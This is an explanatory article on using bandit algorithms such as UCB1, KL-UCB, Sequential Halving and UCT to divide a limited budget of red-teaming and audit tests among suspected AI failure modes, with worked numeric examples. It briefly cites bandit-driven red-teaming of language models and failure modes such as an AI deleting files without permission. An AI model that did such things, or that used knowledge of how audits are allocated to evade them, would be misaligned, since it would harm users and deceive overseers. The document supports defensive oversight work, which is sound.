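# Can the UCT search rule guide how limited oversight and red-teaming effort is divided among possible AI failures?

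## The question, and how UCB and UCT spend a fixed budget

UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", is a rule for searching a large tree of possibilities with a limited number of random samples. Its best-known use is in programs that play board games. From the current position, the program simulates many continuations to the end of the game. It mostly tries moves that have done well so far, but occasionally tries the others in case their early results were bad luck. Each simulated continuation is called a playout, and the program's budget is measured in playouts. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, and the developers of MoGo, a program that plays Go, built their search on it the same year.

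UCT grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines, called arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and decides coin by coin which one to play. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient before anyone knows which treatment works best. Playing the arm with the best record so far earns the most if that arm really is the best, but the gambler has to play the other arms to find out.

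People who look for faults in AI systems face a similar problem. Suppose a team has 1,000 tests to spend on a new system and a list of suspected failure modes. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, such as inventing citations, leaking personal data, or deleting files without permission. Some of the tests may be red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. Others may be audits, in which someone examines one case, usually with human judgement, and decides whether something went wrong. The problem is the same if an automated auditor replaces the team. Splitting the tests evenly would use many of them where the system behaves well, but concentrating on the first failure found could leave the rest of the list barely tested. Can the rule that guides a game program's playouts also guide how the team divides its tests?

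### The UCB1 index

At each branching point UCT applies a simpler rule, UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, devised for a plain row of arms. Here each failure mode on the list is one arm. The team tests every arm once. Before each further test it works out an index for every arm i,

index of arm i = average reward of arm i + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

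and tests the arm with the highest index. The reward is 1 if a test turns up a failure and 0 if it does not, so the average reward is simply the failure rate observed so far. The number of tests on all arms together is n, and nᵢ is the number on arm i alone.

The square root is the exploration bonus, the amount added to an arm's index for having had few tests. It shrinks as nᵢ grows, but halving it takes four times as many tests of that arm. The logarithm raises the bonus as the total number of tests grows, going from 4.6 after 100 tests to 6.9 after 1,000. The index of a neglected arm therefore rises slowly until the arm is tested again, so no arm is ever dropped permanently.

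The form of the bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of s samples falls short of the true mean by at least a is at most e^(−2sa²). Substituting √(2 ln n / s) for a gives a chance of at most n⁻⁴, which after 100 tests is one in a hundred million. The arm's true mean therefore very rarely exceeds its index. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe this way of choosing as optimism in the face of uncertainty. For an auditor, this "optimism" means treating each failure mode as though it were as bad as the evidence still permits.

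Auer and colleagues also proved a bound on UCB1's cumulative regret, the total payoff lost during testing by not always choosing the best arm. If an arm's true mean is below the best arm's by a gap Δ, UCB1 tests it at most about 8 ln n / Δ² times on average in n tests, plus a small constant. With failure rates of 60% and 10% and a budget of 1,000, that limits the weaker arm to about 221 tests. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, so up to a constant factor no rule does better in the long run. The UCB1 bound still holds with some dependence between samples, as long as the expected value of an arm's next reward stays the same regardless of earlier rewards.

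### An example with three categories

Say that after 100 tests the team's record looks like this.

| Category | Failures / tests | Average | Exploration bonus | UCB1 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented citations | 12 / 60 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| B: leaked personal data | 3 / 30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C: unauthorised deletion of files | 0 / 10 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The next test goes to C, the only category that has never failed. Ten clean results are weak evidence, and the bonus reflects that. If C keeps producing clean results, the team keeps testing it until it has had about 22 tests in all, when its index falls below B's (both are then near 0.66). The team then switches between B and C for a while, since A's index is still lower, at about 0.60. If the eleventh test of C instead found a failure, C's average would jump to 0.09 and its index to about 1.01.

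Over the whole budget, the tests do shift toward the category that fails most. UCB1 tends to keep the indices close together because the arm with the highest index gets the next test, and that test lowers the arm's index unless it finds a failure. If the true failure rates were 20% for A, 10% for B and zero for C, and the observed averages stayed close to them, all three indices would be about 0.35 by the thousandth test. A would have received roughly 655 tests, B 230 and C 115. This division would find about 154 failures, compared with about 100 expected from an even split.

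### When failures are rare

Those failure rates are high. Suppose instead that the two worst categories fail in 2% and 1% of tests. To tell them apart by their indices, the bonus must shrink to roughly the gap between them, 0.01. With ln n held at ln 1000, that takes 2 × 6.908 / 0.01², or about 138,000 tests of one arm. The guarantee of at most 8 ln n / Δ² tests doesn't help either, because it allows more than 550,000.

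With 1,000 tests, the bonuses are much larger than the averages, so UCB1 barely favors the category that fails more often. It would divide the budget between these two categories about 530 to 470. With ten categories, one failing at 2% and nine at 1%, the worst would get about 105 tests and each of the others 99 or 100, which is nearly the same allocation as testing the categories in rotation.

One reply is that UCB1 is a poor choice of bandit rule for rare events. Its bonus ignores the size of the average, and it has to be wide enough for an arm that pays out half the time, where chance results vary the most. An arm that pays out once in a hundred tries fluctuates far less. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, analysed an index that takes this into account. In the version that they recommend for practical use, the ceiling for an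 arm with observed average p̂ is the largest value q for which

nᵢ × d(p̂, q) ≤ ln n, where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell a coin of bias p from one of bias q. Near zero, it is much more sensitive than the squared gap that UCB1 uses. For an arm that has never failed, the KL-UCB ceiling is roughly ln n / nᵢ, without UCB1's square root. It reaches 0.01 after about 690 clean tests, compared with the 138,000 that UCB1 needs.

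Garivier and Cappé simulated a case similar to the auditor's, with ten arms that rarely gave a reward: the best in 10% of plays, three in 5%, three in 2% and three in 1%. Over 50,000 simulated runs, KL-UCB's advantage over UCB was more pronounced than in their easier example with reward rates of 90% and 80%. The UCB in that comparison already had a bonus half as large as UCB1's. They also report a danger common to bandit rules. Sometimes the best arm does badly in its first few plays and the rule switches to another arm, returning so rarely that the mistake takes a very long time to correct. In an audit, this would mean neglecting the worst failure mode on the list.

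Thompson sampling, the method from the 1933 paper, reaches a similar result using random draws instead of ceilings. For each arm, the team keeps a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. If the team starts by treating every rate as equally likely, S failures in N tests give a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1. Before each test, the team draws one random value from each arm's distribution and tests the arm with the highest value. An arm with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest value even if its tests have found no failures. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that for yes-or-no rewards this procedure attains the lowest possible long-run rate of regret, as KL-UCB does.

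In the three-category record, the choice of rule changes which category gets test 101. UCB1 picks C. KL-UCB narrowly picks A, with indices of about 0.38 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.37 for C. Thompson sampling also favours A, and C's draw beats A's only about 9% of the time. A team that wants to examine C thoroughly despite its ten clean results would prefer UCB1 here, while one that wants to collect failures would prefer KL-UCB or Thompson sampling.

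Better rules still do not solve the problem when one category fails in 2% of tests and another in 1%. The leading term in the KL-UCB analysis, ln n / d(0.01, 0.02), comes to about 2,200 tests of the 1% category, more than twice the budget of 1,000. The same calculation for UCB with the halved bonus gives about 34,500. Lai and Robbins proved that any rule that does well across all such problems must, in the long run, test the 1% category about as often as KL-UCB does. Their result concerns very large budgets and is only a rough guide at 1,000 tests, but it suggests that a better rule would gain little here. Switching rules helps when one category fails much more often than the others. If the worst category fails in 10% of tests, the KL-UCB figure for a 1% category falls to about 97.

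Even so, 1,000 tests do give some information about the two categories. An even split would show, on average, ten failures in the 2% category and five in the other, and the 2% category would come out ahead about seven times in eight. That comparison concerns only the final recommendation, and the payoff lost when that recommendation is wrong is a separate quantity called simple regret.

### From a list to a tree

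Failure modes have parts. A system may invent citations in legal questions but seldom in medical ones, and within legal questions it may do so mainly when the user asks for old cases. UCT handles such nested categories by treating every node of the tree as a bandit problem of its own. In an audit one round would run through these steps:

1. **Selection.** The team starts at the root and picks the failure mode with the highest index, then the highest-scoring branch under that failure mode, and so on down until it reaches a node with a branch that it has not yet tried.
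2. **Expansion.** It adds the untried branch to the tree, for instance legal questions about cases from before 1950.
3. **Playout.** It runs one test there and notes the result. A game program would play the rest of the game at this step, often with random moves.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the test count and the average of every node on the path back to the root. One failure about an old case raises the average for old cases, for legal questions and for invented citations as a whole.

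When the budget runs out, the algorithm in Kocsis and Szepesvári's paper returns the branch at the root with the highest average.

In a tree, unlike a flat list, the average at an upper node depends on how the tests below it are divided, and that changes as the search learns. At first the tests of invented citations are spread over law, medicine and history. Later most of them go to law, and the average for the whole failure mode rises even though the system has not changed. The proof for UCB1 assumes a fixed mean, so Kocsis and Szepesvári extended it to means that drift and then settle. They used a bonus of 2C√(ln t / s), where t is the number of visits to the node, s is the number of visits to one of its branches, and C is a constant that must be large enough to cover the drift (at C = 1/√2 the bonus is the same as UCB1's). They proved that, with a suitable C, the error in the estimated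 value at the root shrinks roughly as (ln n)/n and the probability of returning the wrong branch goes to zero. The theorem gives rates of convergence but no figure for a budget of 1,000 tests.

Their experiments give some idea of how much selective sampling helps. They generated random game trees, some with two branches at each node and a depth of 20, others with eight branches and a depth of eight, and ran each method 200 times on each of 200 trees. When playouts were spread evenly over the moves, the rate of wrong choices stopped falling while it was still substantial, whereas UCT converged to the right move. The number of playouts UCT needed grew as B^(D/2), where B is the number of branches and D the depth, while the number of complete lines of play in the tree grows as B^D. This growth rate matched that of alpha-beta search, the classical method of searching a game tree while skipping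 lines that cannot affect the result.

The gain depends on returning to the same nodes. Kocsis and Szepesvári note that if the search seldom meets a node twice, UCT degenerates into uniform sampling, because it has no earlier results to guide it. An audit can quickly run into this problem. Ten failure modes, each with ten subject areas and ten styles of request, make 1,000 end points, so a budget of 1,000 tests allows only one test of each. With that budget, the team could perhaps use two levels of the tree, and only if it kept the number of branches small.

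### What stands for what in an audit

| In game search | In an audit |
|---|---|
| Current position | The system under test |
| Branch at the root | A failure mode |
| Branches further down | Narrower versions of that failure mode |
| Playout | One test |
| Reward for a won game | 1 for a failure, 0 for a clean result |
| Move returned at the end | The failure mode that the team reports as the worst |

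The counterpart of cumulative regret is the number of additional failures the team would have found if it had put every test into the category that fails most often. This measure ignores severity, so the fiftieth invented citation counts as much as the first deleted file.

Some of the conditions behind the rule are part of the mathematics, and others come from the setting in which programmers use it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish slot machines with fixed odds, for which researchers designed UCB, from a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoffs and may watch how the gambler plays. For the rigged casino they turn to a different, randomised algorithm, Exp3. Applying UCB or UCT to an audit assumes the following:

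- cheap samples, so that the team can afford a great many tests;
- independent samples, so that each test of a category brings fresh evidence;
- stationary payoffs, meaning that the distribution of results in a category does not change over time;
- rewards of bounded size, on a scale such as 0 to 1 that the team fixes in advance;
- a subject that does not react to inspection.

### Earlier proposals for dividing oversight

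Bandit rules are already used to generate tests of language models. *Red-Bandit* (2025) treats different styles of attack as arms and uses UCB, among other rules, to pick the style most likely to draw an unsafe answer from the model. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) addresses the search for high-impact failures under a limited budget. There is less work on the separate task of dividing human overseers' time. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a single relationship between a person and the AI agent she supervises while it runs. Only the person knows what she wants, and only the agent knows how good its proposed action is. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026) is closer to the task because it rations human audits. A language model scores several options at low cost, and people check some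 of the scores to help identify the best option. In synthetic tests, its rule for allocating audits brought a 48% gain over spreading them evenly.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) is the closest proposal found for dividing human oversight with a UCB rule. In its setting, a firm uses a language model to predict, for example, how customers would answer survey questions, and can pay people for a limited number of real answers to correct the predictions. Each question has a difficulty A, the variance in human answers that remains after the firm has made the best use of the model's prediction. If the firm knew every difficulty, it would divide the human answers in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is the importance of the question and c is the cost of one answer. Because the firm doesn't know the difficulties, the proposed policy estimates each A from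 the answers collected so far and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then buys the next answer for the question where, by this estimate, another answer would reduce error most per unit of cost.

In a simulation with 2,000 human answers, the quantity the policy tries to minimise ended 3.4% above the ideal value, compared with 36.4% for an even split. The gains on real data were smaller. In a survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the policy matched the accuracy of an even split with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. When Ye and colleagues constructed cases in which importance, cost and difficulty all varied together, the policy's error was up to 40% lower than an even split's. The weights and costs would be useful to a team of auditors because some failures matter more than others and some tests take longer, and UCB1 includes neither.

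But the policy of Ye and colleagues minimises error in estimates, which is a different goal from finding failures. If the system fails every test in a category, the results have no variance, so the policy would soon stop checking that category, while UCB1 would give it nearly the whole budget. When failures are rare, the policy favours the worse category more than UCB1 does. For example, with yes-or-no results, no model predictions to help, and equal weights and costs, the best division for estimation between categories that fail in 2% and 1% of tests is about 585 to 415. UCB1 divides the tests 530 to 470, even though it is meant to seek out the worse category.

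## How computer Go programs choose one move after a fixed number of playouts

A Go program has to choose one move when its thinking time runs out. The game is hard to search because each turn offers about 200 possible moves, compared with 37 in chess, and a game of Go lasts around 300 turns. Counting pieces gives a chess program a fair idea of who is ahead, but it tells a Go program little. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, rated the best known formulas for judging a Go position at beginner level. Programs that use playouts replace such a formula with the share of playouts they win.

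UCT determines which moves get those playouts. After this kind of tree search arrived in 2006, Go programs rose from weak kyu (lower amateur) ranks to professional level on the 9×9 board and strong amateur level on the 19×19 board. MoGo was the first program to reach master level on the 9×9 board and the first to beat a professional. Two additions to UCT also made a large difference, according to *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011). One pools results for the same move across nearby positions, and the other gives each new position a learned starting estimate.

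A playout that begins with a terrible move does a Go program no harm beyond the computing time it uses, because only the move the program finally chooses counts in the game. Gelly and Silver acknowledge in a footnote that the search tree is not a true bandit problem, because exploration during planning carries no real penalty.

### Cumulative and simple regret

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, started from the same observation and used MoGo as a motivating example. A playout takes the same amount of computation for a good move as for a bad one, so they doubted that a rule designed to avoid bad moves during the search suited a Go program. They contrasted trials for a severe disease, where every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers, with cosmetics testing, where a company can try poor formulas for a cream without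 much harm because what matters is the one it finally sells.

The two situations call for different measures. Let μ* be the mean payoff of the best arm, Iₜ the arm that the tester tries at step t, and Jₙ the arm that the tester recommends after n tests. Then

cumulative regret: Rₙ = Σₜ (μ* − μ(Iₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, n

simple regret: rₙ = μ* − μ(Jₙ)

An audit might have eight categories and 240 tests, with category A failing in 40% of tests, B in 25%, and C to H in 5% each. As before, a failure counts as a payoff of 1, so the "best" arm is the category that fails most. An even split gives each category 30 tests, and its expected cumulative regret is 30 × 0.15 + 180 × 0.35 = 67.5 missed failures. The simple regret depends only on which category the team's final report names as the worst. It is zero for A, 0.15 for B, and 0.35 for any other category.

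A team testing a system before release is mostly in the same position as the cosmetics company. A sandbox test takes the same work whether or not it finds a failure, and what matters is the final report. Cumulative regret becomes relevant when finding a failure also prevents some harm, for instance when auditors review a live system and can reverse the errors they catch.

### Why low cumulative regret can lead to a worse final choice

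Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict. Suppose a rule guarantees that, for every set of arms with yes-or-no payoffs, its expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function ε(n). Then for any three or more such arms with different means, all below 1, there is some ordering of the arms for which

expected rₙ ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D·ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second-best, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this minimum becomes. For UCB1, ε(n) is ln n, so the right-hand side becomes (Δ/2) × n^(−D). UCB1's simple regret therefore falls at best polynomially in the number of tests.

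The proof considers the case where the category that fails most and the one that fails least both pass all their tests. The team then cannot tell them apart, and under at least one labelling of the categories it will often recommend the wrong one. A category with failure rate μ passes m tests in a row with probability (1 − μ)^m. A rule with low cumulative regret runs few tests on a category that looks harmless, so m grows only as fast as ln n, where n is the total number of tests, and the chance that both categories pass every test shrinks only as a power of n. Going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 raises ln n by a third, whereas an even split would give every category ten times as many tests.

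With an even split over K arms, followed by a recommendation of the arm with the highest average, the expected simple regret is at most

Σᵢ Δᵢ × e^(−Δᵢ²·n/K)

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. This falls exponentially. In the eight-category audit, the bound is about 0.13 after 240 tests and 0.0002 after 2,400.

### Small and moderate budgets

The lower bound applies when n is large. In the same paper, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB-type rules can do better than even sampling at moderate budgets. The exponent for even sampling contains the squared gap divided by the number of arms, which can be tiny. With 20 arms and a gap of 0.1, the exponential term takes 10,000 tests to fall to e^(−5). By then, a UCB rule has moved most of its tests to the few arms that might be the best.

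Two simulations with 20 arms, each repeated 10,000 times, compared the UCB rules with sampling all arms equally. In one simulation, equal sampling did well for up to about 80 tests. With more tests, the UCB rules had lower simple regret in both simulations. Equal sampling must eventually overtake them, but the simulations never reached that point because simple regret is usually too small by then for a computer to register. Recommending the arm with the highest average also worked better than recommending the most-tested arm, although the theoretical guarantee was stronger for the most-tested arm.

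Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, changed the bonus to suit a final recommendation. Their rule, UCB-E, replaces the 2 ln n inside UCB1's square root with a constant a that grows in proportion to the budget. The best setting they could prove is

a = (25/36) × (n − K)/H₁, where H₁ = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²

In this sum, the best arm's gap is its distance from the second-best arm. H₁ measures how hard the problem is, and finding the best arm takes on the order of H₁ tests.

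For the eight categories, H₁ is about 138. With 240 tests, the formula sets a to about 1.2, while UCB1's 2 ln n is about 11. So at this budget UCB1 explores more than UCB-E, the rule designed to explore heavily. UCB-E explores more only above about 3,200 tests. An auditor with a few hundred tests therefore has little reason to worry that UCB1 will explore too little. UCB-E also has a practical problem, because H₁ depends on the gaps between failure rates, which the team is trying to learn.

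### Eliminating categories in rounds

Successive Rejects, the second rule in the paper by Audibert and colleagues, needs no such knowledge. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases. In each phase it tests all remaining arms equally often, and then it drops the one with the lowest average. By the end of phase k, every remaining arm has had

nₖ = (n − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)) tests, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

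With eight categories and 240 tests, the first category drops out after 14 tests of its own and the second after 15. The last two get 53 tests each, and the whole procedure uses 236 tests. With only two categories, the rule splits the tests evenly, which Audibert and colleagues describe as optimal in that case.

Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed a simpler schedule, called Sequential Halving, in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013). It takes log₂ K rounds, rounded up, and gives each round the same share of the budget. After each round, it drops the half of the arms with the lowest averages. For eight categories and 240 tests, this means three rounds of 80:

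| Round | Categories left | Tests of each | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 |

Sequential Halving gives the first four categories it eliminates ten tests each and the two finalists 70 each, more than twice as many as an even split would. The finalists will usually be A and B, the only pair that is hard to tell apart. If the team ranks categories on all their tests so far, it names the wrong category about 4% of the time, compared with about 10% for an even split. UCB1 would spend roughly 77 tests on A, 39 on B and 21 on each of the others, and a fixed division in those proportions would be wrong about 5% of the time. Sequential Halving would even find slightly more failures than UCB1, around 50 compared with 47, so the two kinds of regret do not yet conflict at this budget.

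Working in rounds also suits human reviewers. A team using UCB1 has to wait for each result before choosing the next test, but with Sequential Halving it can run 80 tests at once and send them all out for review. The drawback is that a category eliminated in an early round is never tested again. If category A failed in 40% of tests and the seven others in 20%, the first round would eliminate A about 11% of the time. When failures are rare, the first elimination is close to random, because a category that fails 2% of the time has an 82% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

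The proven guarantees are much weaker than the performance in this example. Successive Rejects has an error probability of at most

(K(K − 1)/2) × e^(−(n − K)/(L·H₂))

where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² when the arms are ranked from best to worst. H₂ is about 89 for the eight categories. At 240 tests, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information, and it falls below 5% only at about 1,250 tests. In *UCB Exploration for Fixed-Budget Bayesian Best Arm Identification* (Zhu and Qiu, 2024), this gap between theory and practice becomes an argument against judging rules by their exponential rates. Zhu and Qiu show that the guarantee for UCB-E is no better than polynomial when the leading arms are close together. With 10,000 tests, any gap below 0.223 is already small enough for this to happen.

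Their alternative is a UCB rule that assumes the arms' means come from a common bell curve. It estimates the curve from the data and shifts each arm's average toward the overall mean, most strongly for arms with few tests. This rule beat both elimination methods across a broad range of problems. It might suit an audit with similar failure rates across categories, but the shift could hide a single category that is much worse than the rest.

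*On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh, 2016) adjusts the elimination schedule of Successive Rejects by raising the divisor K + 1 − k to a power. A power above 1 leaves more of the budget for the last few arms, while a power below 1 uses more of it in the early phases. In many of the paper's experiments, a suitable power beat both standard methods, but which power is suitable depends on how the gaps are distributed.

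None of these schedules helps when there are more arms than tests. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, handled this case by running Sequential Halving on random subsets of the arms, each larger than the last. Their guarantee is for finding an arm close to the best, which takes far fewer tests when many arms are good. A team with 1,000 narrow versions of its failure modes and a few hundred tests could use this method to find one of the worse ones, but couldn't be sure it was the worst.

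### Tree searches that use elimination

Game programs have adopted Sequential Halving mainly at the root of the tree, where the program chooses the move it will play. UCB-type rules still make sense below the root, because a node's average there is useful only if most of its playouts follow good moves. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) lists programs that use halving at the root and UCB-type rules below it, along with one, SHOT, that uses halving throughout the tree.

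The best-known version is Gumbel search, which Danihelka and colleagues developed in 2022 for the AlphaZero family of programs, which learn games by playing against themselves and use a neural network to suggest promising moves. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) explains that Danihelka and colleagues reasoned that the search budget is often known in advance, so the program should minimise simple regret at the root. The method adds random noise to the network's score for each move, keeps the highest-scoring moves as candidates, and runs Sequential Halving on them. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), it addresses a weakness of the original AlphaZero, whose search is not guaranteed to improve on the network's own suggestions when there are few simulations. In an audit, the auditors' prior suspicion about each failure mode would take the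 place of the network's score.

The method is also used outside games. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) applies it to a standard procedure for solving optimisation problems exactly. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) uses it to choose the next sentence in a language model's reasoning, where every simulation requires computationally intensive calls to the model. That paper's worked example has the same structure as the eight-category audit, at a tenth of the size. It divides 24 simulations among eight candidates over three rounds, giving each surviving candidate one simulation in the first round, two in the second and four in the third.

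The evidence that halving at the root improves play is mixed. Sequential Halving needs its budget set from the start, so Sagers, Winands and Soemers (2024) designed a version that can be stopped at any time in *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In ten board games, it was competitive with both Sequential Halving and UCB1, but this does not show a clear advantage for elimination. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports no benefit from adding halving to a search that runs many simulations in parallel. The later rounds forced all the parallel searches onto the same few moves, which can make them less varied. The theory for trees is also still developing. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) studies how a search with exactly T samples can limit the chance of recommending a move that is worse than the best by more than a margin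 ε.

### The worst category, or a verdict on every category

A Go program needs one move, but an audit may need a different kind of answer. A team deciding what to fix first wants to know the worst category. A team deciding whether to release the system may need a pass or fail for every category. If a team wants a list of distinct defects, a second example of a known defect adds nothing.

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare finding the best arms to a contest and sorting arms by a fixed standard to an exam. In the exam, the tester sets a threshold τ and must say which arms have means above it. What makes an arm difficult is its distance from the threshold, |μᵢ − τ|, and its distance from the best arm no longer matters. If the tester knew these distances, a near-optimal plan would keep (tests of arm i) × (distance)²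 the same for all arms. Locatelli and colleagues' rule, APT, estimates the distances as it goes along. At each step it tests the arm with the smallest value of

√nᵢ × (|average of arm i − τ| + ε)

where ε is a margin within which mistakes do not count. The rule doesn't need to know the budget, and each arm can have its own threshold. An auditor could accept invented citations in 5% of tests but unauthorised deletion of files in only 0.1%.

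Suppose the limit in the eight-category audit is a failure rate of 20%, with no margin for error. Category B, at 25%, is then the difficult case because it is close to the limit, while A is so far over it that it needs few tests. The table shows roughly how each approach would divide 240 tests. The figures for Sequential Halving apply if A and B reach the final, and those for the pass-or-fail plan apply if the team knows each category's true distance from the limit.

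| Category | Even split | UCB1 | Sequential Halving | Pass or fail at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails 40%) | 30 | 77 | 70 | 9 |
| B (fails 25%) | 30 | 39 | 70 | 139 |
| C to H (fail 5% each) | 30 each | 21 each | 10 or 30 each | 15 each |

The worst category gets the most tests under UCB1 and the fewest under the pass-or-fail plan. With 1,000 tests, the plan would misjudge at least one of the eight categories about 1% of the time, compared with 8% for an even split. With only 240 tests, the even split does better, misjudging at least one category about 22% of the time, compared with 31% for the plan. The plan's nine tests of A and 15 of each mild category leave too much to chance, and even its 139 tests of B are too few for a reliable verdict. Like the exponential rates for simple regret, the formula describes what works when there are many tests.

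*Thresholding Bandits with Augmented UCB* (Mukherjee, Naveen and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that outperformed APT in simulations by also estimating how much each arm's results vary. This could matter for rare failures, because their yes-or-no results vary little.

Both groups count the whole exercise as a failure if even one category is wrongly placed above or below the limit. That standard suits cases where any undetected breach would make release unsafe. In *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019) instead minimise the expected number of misjudged categories, which gives a team less reason to spend most of its budget on one borderline case.

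## A constructed tree in which UCT almost never reaches the best branch

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually finds the best branch of a tree, but their theorem does not specify how long this takes. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree in which UCT would need longer to find the best branch than any computer could run. The tree has no opponent and no randomness, so neither causes the delay. In an audit, the leaf with the highest reward would be the worst failure, and a team that followed UCT could miss it in the same way.

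### Rewards that fall on the way to the best one

The tree has depth D, and every node on its main path offers two actions. At step d, action 2 leaves the main path, and every leaf beyond it has a reward of (D − d)/D. Action 1 continues along the path. At the last step, action 2 gives a reward of 0 and action 1 gives a reward of 1, the highest in the tree. With D = 20, leaving at the first step gives 0.95, leaving at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0.05 at the nineteenth.

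UCT tries action 2 first at each new node, so its first round pays 0.95. In the second round it takes action 1 at the root, leaves at the next node and gets 0.90. From then on, the average beyond the root's action 1 is at most 0.90 until the search finds the reward of 1. UCT therefore continues along the path only when the exploration bonus makes up a difference of at least 0.05. With the UCB1 bonus, this requires

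√(2 ln n / n₁) ≥ 0.05, or n₁ ≤ 800 ln n

where n is the number of rounds so far and n₁ is the number that took action 1 at the root. A full tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves. After that many rounds, enough to try every leaf once, n₁ is at most about 11,100. The same comparison recurs at every later node. Continuing has the lower average, so UCT chooses it only while it has had fewer visits than leaving, and at most half the visits go on to the next node. Halving 11,100 repeatedly leaves nothing after the fourteenth step, six short of the reward.

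### Counting the rounds

Coquelin and Munos also considered a bonus that explores more, √(√p / m), where p is the number of visits to a node and m the number of visits to one of its branches. Let n_d be the number of rounds that have followed the main path for at least d steps. For the search to continue at step d, the bonus for continuing must exceed the bonus for leaving by at least 1/D, so

√(√n_(d−1) / n_d) ≥ 1/D, which gives n_(d−1) ≥ n_d² / D⁴

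Each step back toward the root roughly squares the number of visits needed. For a tree of depth D = 20, Coquelin and Munos calculated that the search needs at least 10^156837 rounds to reach the reward of 1, but they made a mistake in the exponents of D⁴. They added 1 + 2 + 3 + …, while repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4 + …. With the right exponents, the recursion alone does not prove that the number of visits grows, because squaring a number and dividing it by D⁴ makes it larger only if it was already above D⁴, which is 160,000 at depth 20.

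Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired the proof by using the halving described above. Going back toward the root, the count at least doubles at each step until it is large enough for the squaring to take over. Working through the square-root rule step by step for D = 20 gives these approximate counts:

| Steps along the main path | Visits there before the search first reaches the reward of 1 |
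|---|---|
| 19 | 1 |
| 15 | 38 |
| 10 | 7,500 |
| 8 | 205,000 |
| 5 | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 10²⁸ |
| 0 (the root) | 10¹⁸⁹ |

The corrected number is far smaller than the published one but just as unreachable.

The usual logarithmic bonus requires even more visits because it replaces the squaring with an exponential, n_(d−1) ≥ e^(n_d / 2D²). By the doubling argument, the node four steps along the path needs at least 32,768 visits. The node before it then needs at least e⁴¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, and the one before that needs e raised to the power of nearly 8 × 10¹⁴, with two more steps to go before the root.

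Orseau and Munos extended the argument to AlphaZero's search rule. If its neural network gives both actions equal weight and the exploration constant is 4, their formula yields at least 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) rounds for D = 20. In simulations on this tree, *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) found that UCT began to have trouble at a depth of only 10.

### An average of the search's own choices

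UCB1 works on a row of slot machines because an arm's index almost always lies above the arm's true mean. In a tree, the searcher wants the value of the best leaf below a node, but the node's average describes only the leaves visited so far. The bonus allows for random error in the samples but not for better leaves that the search hasn't visited. After the million rounds in the example, the index for the root's action 1 is about 0.955, although the best leaf beyond it has a reward of 1.

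Coquelin and Munos call UCT too "optimistic", meaning that its upper bounds are not true upper bounds, so it explores too little. Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem still holds, but the constructed tree shows how long UCT can take to converge.

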